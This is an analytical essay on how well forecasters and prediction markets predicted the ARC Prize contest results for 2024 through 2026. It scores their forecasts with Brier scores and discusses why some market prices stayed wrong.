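A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5% and received $25,000. ARC Prize (2024) confirmed that MindsAI's score of 55.5% did not count because the team had not published its code. The third-best score was 40%.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) asked which of five bands the winner's score would fall in. It closed the morning after the contest ended, with 45 forecasters. The table shows their final combined forecast and its squared errors, first against the actual result and then against the result if MindsAI had published.

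| Winning score | Forecast | Squared error, ARChitects win (53.5%) | Squared error, MindsAI wins (55.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% to 55% | 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 55% to 70% | 94% | 0.8836 | 0.0036 |
| 70% to 85% | 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 85% or higher | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score | | 1.845 | 0.005 |

A score of 1.845 is close to the worst possible. A forecast of 20% on each band would have scored 0.80. The forecasters had almost certainly seen MindsAI's 55.5% on the live leaderboard, which showed private scores that year, and assumed the leader would take first prize. MindsAI's score was only half a percentage point above the bottom of its band, so the band below became the right answer as soon as the team dropped out.

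The plain Brier score is harsh here because it ignores the order of the bands, so a miss by one band is penalized as much as a miss by three. A gentler method scores the forecast separately at each boundary (whether the winner's score was below 40%, below 55% and so on) and averages the results. This gives 0.48 on the same scale from 0 to 2.

The forecasters could still have avoided much of the error. The rule on publishing code was public, and MindsAI was a strong team with a reason to keep its methods private. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance that MindsAI would keep them private, and split the forecast 30/70 between the two bands, would have scored 0.98. ARC Prize later concluded that its open-source incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded startups.

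### 2025: NVARC wins with 24.03%

NVARC solved about 29 of the 120 private puzzles in 2025, at $0.20 a puzzle, and won $25,000. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI, which published this time, came third with 12.64%. ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC's program as a combination of two kinds of model, built using synthetic puzzles.

The main model was an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 approach. It relied on test-time training, using the hidden puzzles' example pairs. A few pairs provide very little training data, so programs of this kind also train on altered copies. In the toy puzzle with the spreading colours, for instance, a program could mirror both grids or change every 1 to a 4, and the rule would still hold.

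The other part came from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It starts from a draft answer and revises it up to 16 times. In each round it updates an internal state several times, then uses that state to correct the draft. On its own it scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau won the $50,000 first prize for papers, twice what NVARC received for the top score.

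Forecasters did much better on the winning score this time. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) opened in July and drew 17 forecasters. In their final forecast, they put 54% on the correct band (20% to 30%), 28% on the band above and 13% on the band below. The forecast's Brier score was 0.31, compared with 0.875 for an even spread over the eight bands. The Brier score was below 0.04 when the forecast was scored boundary by boundary.

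ARC Prize's undated contest standings put a team called Giotto.ai first with 27.08%, but it does not appear among the winners. The leader had again failed to win, but this made no difference to the forecast because 27.08% and the winning score of 24.03% fall in the same band, which was a little lucky. The question's terms also now said that a disqualified entry's score would not count.

The live leaderboard, now semi-private, was less informative than in 2024. Three teams appear in both the standings and the list of winners, and all three scored lower on the private set. The ARChitects lost less than half a point, MindsAI lost almost three points, and Guillermo Barbadillo fell from 11.94% to 6.53%. With so few puzzles, chance could explain much of these drops.

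Metaculus had asked what the top score on that leaderboard would be on 31 August. When the question closed on 1 August, its 124 forecasters had a median of 23.95%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 21.96% to 26.68%. The median is close to NVARC's 24.03% only by coincidence, since NVARC's score came from different puzzles and a later date. If Giotto.ai already had its 27.08% by the end of August, the result was just above the middle half of the forecast.

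Manifold's traders were more optimistic. Manifold once showed an expected winning score of 41.5%, which was more than 17 points too high. Its market *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?* stood at 17% on 14 July, had fallen to 6% by 29 October, and resolved NO on 5 December. The Brier scores for those two prices are 0.029 and 0.004.

Some of the early optimism on Manifold's question, later titled *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, may have come from traders who were thinking of the wrong systems. The question covered only the entry that won the top Kaggle prize, but one trader asked whether a score from any AI lab would count. In the comments, another recalled that a linked market had passed 50% before OpenAI released GPT-5, which then "underperformed". A third asked what commercial models had to do with the question. By the day it resolved NO, ARC Prize had verified Poetiq's system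 at 54%, which would have been enough for a YES if any system's score had counted.

Manifold traders had already lost mana by misreading Ryan Greenblatt's question about systems used through an API. After o3's low-compute run fell just short of the threshold, one trader sold a YES position and regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

### What traders paid for a Grand Prize in 2025

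On 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI announced o3, Jacob Pfau's Manifold market gave a 49% chance that the Grand Prize would be claimed by the end of 2025. The market was busy for this topic, with 202 traders and Ṁ370,000 in trades.

That price was defensible, because the best private score had risen from 33% to 55.5% in five months, and another rise of the same size would have brought it to 78%. One trader bought YES at 54% and cited a new paper by Akyürek and colleagues, in which test-time training combined with program generation had reached 61.9% on the public puzzles. Not everyone had such evidence, and one user who was asked to explain an optimistic view began the reply with "Vibes based for the most part".

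However, ARC Prize had already said publicly earlier that month that it intended to launch ARC-AGI-2 alongside the 2025 contest, which made it doubtful that anyone would still run the old version.

By 12 March 2025, Pfau's question had dropped to 29%, according to the list of related questions on Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* In the meantime, o3 had shown that a program could pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1. The fall suggests that traders gave this result less weight than the coming change of puzzles or o3's very high cost, but the price alone can't show which.

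ARC Prize reported on 5 December 2025 that the Grand Prize remained unclaimed, so both 2025 questions in the table should have resolved NO. The last column gives the profit from buying NO at the listed price and holding it until the question resolved. At a price of 49%, for example, a NO share costs Ṁ0.51 and pays Ṁ1.

| Question | Date | Price of YES | Brier score | Return on NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
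| Pfau, end of 2025 | 16 December 2024 | 49% | 0.240 | 96% |
| Pfau, end of 2025 | 12 March 2025 | 29% | 0.084 | 41% |
| Pfau, end of 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 12% | 0.014 | 14% |
| Before January 2026 | 12 March 2025 | 12% | 0.014 | 14% |
| Before January 2026 | 13 September 2025 | 8% | 0.006 | 9% |
| Before January 2026 | 24 November 2025 | 9% | 0.008 | 10% |

The 49% price had a barely better Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%. A single outcome cannot show that the price was too high, because events with a 49% chance fail to happen about half the time. The low prices have excellent Brier scores, but the score is a poor test of them because it differs by only 0.008 between forecasts of 9% and 1%, even though the 9% forecast makes the event nine times as likely.

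### Why one price was still 9% after entries closed

The odd price is the 9% shown for the January 2026 question in a copy of its Manifold page from 24 November. The true chance was surely well under 1%. Entries had closed on 3 November, and the leader's semi-private score in ARC Prize's standings was almost 58 points short of 85%. ARC Prize had not yet announced private scores, but these could hardly have been three times as high as the semi-private ones.

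Traders' reluctance to tie up their mana is a possible explanation for the 9% price, but it seems a weak one because the question had only 38 days left. A NO share pays nothing until the question resolves, so a trader with better uses for the mana has good reason to leave a small error alone when a question has years to run. Here, buying NO with the market at 9% would have earned 9.9% in 38 days, or nearly 150% a year if a trader could have kept repeating it, and few traders can have had many better options.

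Neglect explains the price better. On 13 September, when Manifold showed the same question at 8%, it had 78 traders and Ṁ47,000 in trades. The November copy shows the same number of traders and the same volume. No new trader had joined in ten weeks, and less than about Ṁ1,000 had changed hands, although the contest had ended in between. Each purchase of NO also pushes the price down, so the 10% return was available only on the first shares, and a trader who corrected the price would have earned little.

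The prices of related questions support this. On 29 October, Manifold traders gave a 6% chance to a winning score of at least 50%. Any entry that reached 85% would also have passed 50%, so the Grand Prize should have been priced at no more than 6%, not at 8% or 9%. If the 6% and 9% prices were ever available at the same time, a trader could have bought YES on the easier target and NO on the harder one for Ṁ0.97 and received at least Ṁ1 whatever the winning score was, as long as the 85% threshold stayed in place.

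Other questions about the prize were just as inconsistent. In March 2025, prices on the "Before what year" question implied a 99.6% chance of a claim before 2030, while a separate yes-or-no question with the same deadline stood at 79%. The "Before what year" question had only 27 traders. A later, undated copy of its Manifold page shows one more trader and another Ṁ80 in trades. Between the two copies, the price of a claim before 2025 rose from 0.6% to 0.8%, even though such a claim was already impossible.

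### 2026: four teams pass 85%

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, 67 points above NVARC's score a year earlier. Tufa Labs, the name MindsAI competed under in 2025, came second. Two more teams passed 85%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, all the winning programs are open source and run offline.

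Many more teams took part, with 8,466 submitting 98,208 entries across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests on Kaggle, compared with 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025. Entrants also had much better open models to build on, but those can't be the whole explanation, because a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is well above NVARC's winning score, although the two scores come from different hidden sets. A larger computing allowance could have helped too, since ARC Prize set new hardware limits for the 2026 contest.

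The four teams split the $150,000 bonus, although under the posted terms all of it should have gone to the first team to qualify. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at about $450,000 across the score and paper tracks, which is consistent with the EconoTimes report that Chen won the Grand Prize. First place ($75,000), the Grand Prize ($275,000) and an equal quarter of the bonus ($37,500) add up to $387,500, and the rest could have come from the paper awards. Without the Grand Prize, Chen would have won only $112,500 from the ARC-AGI-2 track.

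The question about a claim before January 2027 should therefore resolve YES. Here the traders had been too pessimistic:

| Date | Price of YES | Brier score if YES | Return on YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | 45% | 0.303 | 122% |
| 16 December 2025 | 55% | 0.203 | 82% |
| 7 February 2026 | 46% | 0.292 | 117% |
| 17 June 2026 | 45% | 0.303 | 122% |

The highest price was 55%, on Manifold in December 2025, days after NVARC had won with 24.03%. A similar question about the end of 2026 had stood at 32% in late October. Between those dates, commercial systems passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2, and traders seem to have expected open programs to follow within a year, which they did.

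The price on Manifold then slipped to 46% by February. It was still 45% in mid-June. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% that month, and ARC Prize had by then stopped requiring 85% for its main award. Both developments should have raised the price of YES. But only eight traders had joined since February, and new trades totaled about Ṁ2,000, so this price too may have been partly out of date.

The trader who had estimated 12% that spring did worse still, with a Brier score of 0.77, though their order was only for Ṁ45. On Manifold, the trader cited the gap between NVARC's score and the threshold, as well as the history of ARC-AGI-1, which had "plateaued for years before saturating". But those years of slow progress came before the prize existed. Once ARC Prize offered money for it, the best score rose by more than 22 points in five months, which was the more relevant precedent. The trader also took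 the announcement of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that ARC Prize expected nobody to solve ARC-AGI-2, but in December 2025 the organisers had described the remaining accuracy gap as mainly an engineering problem.
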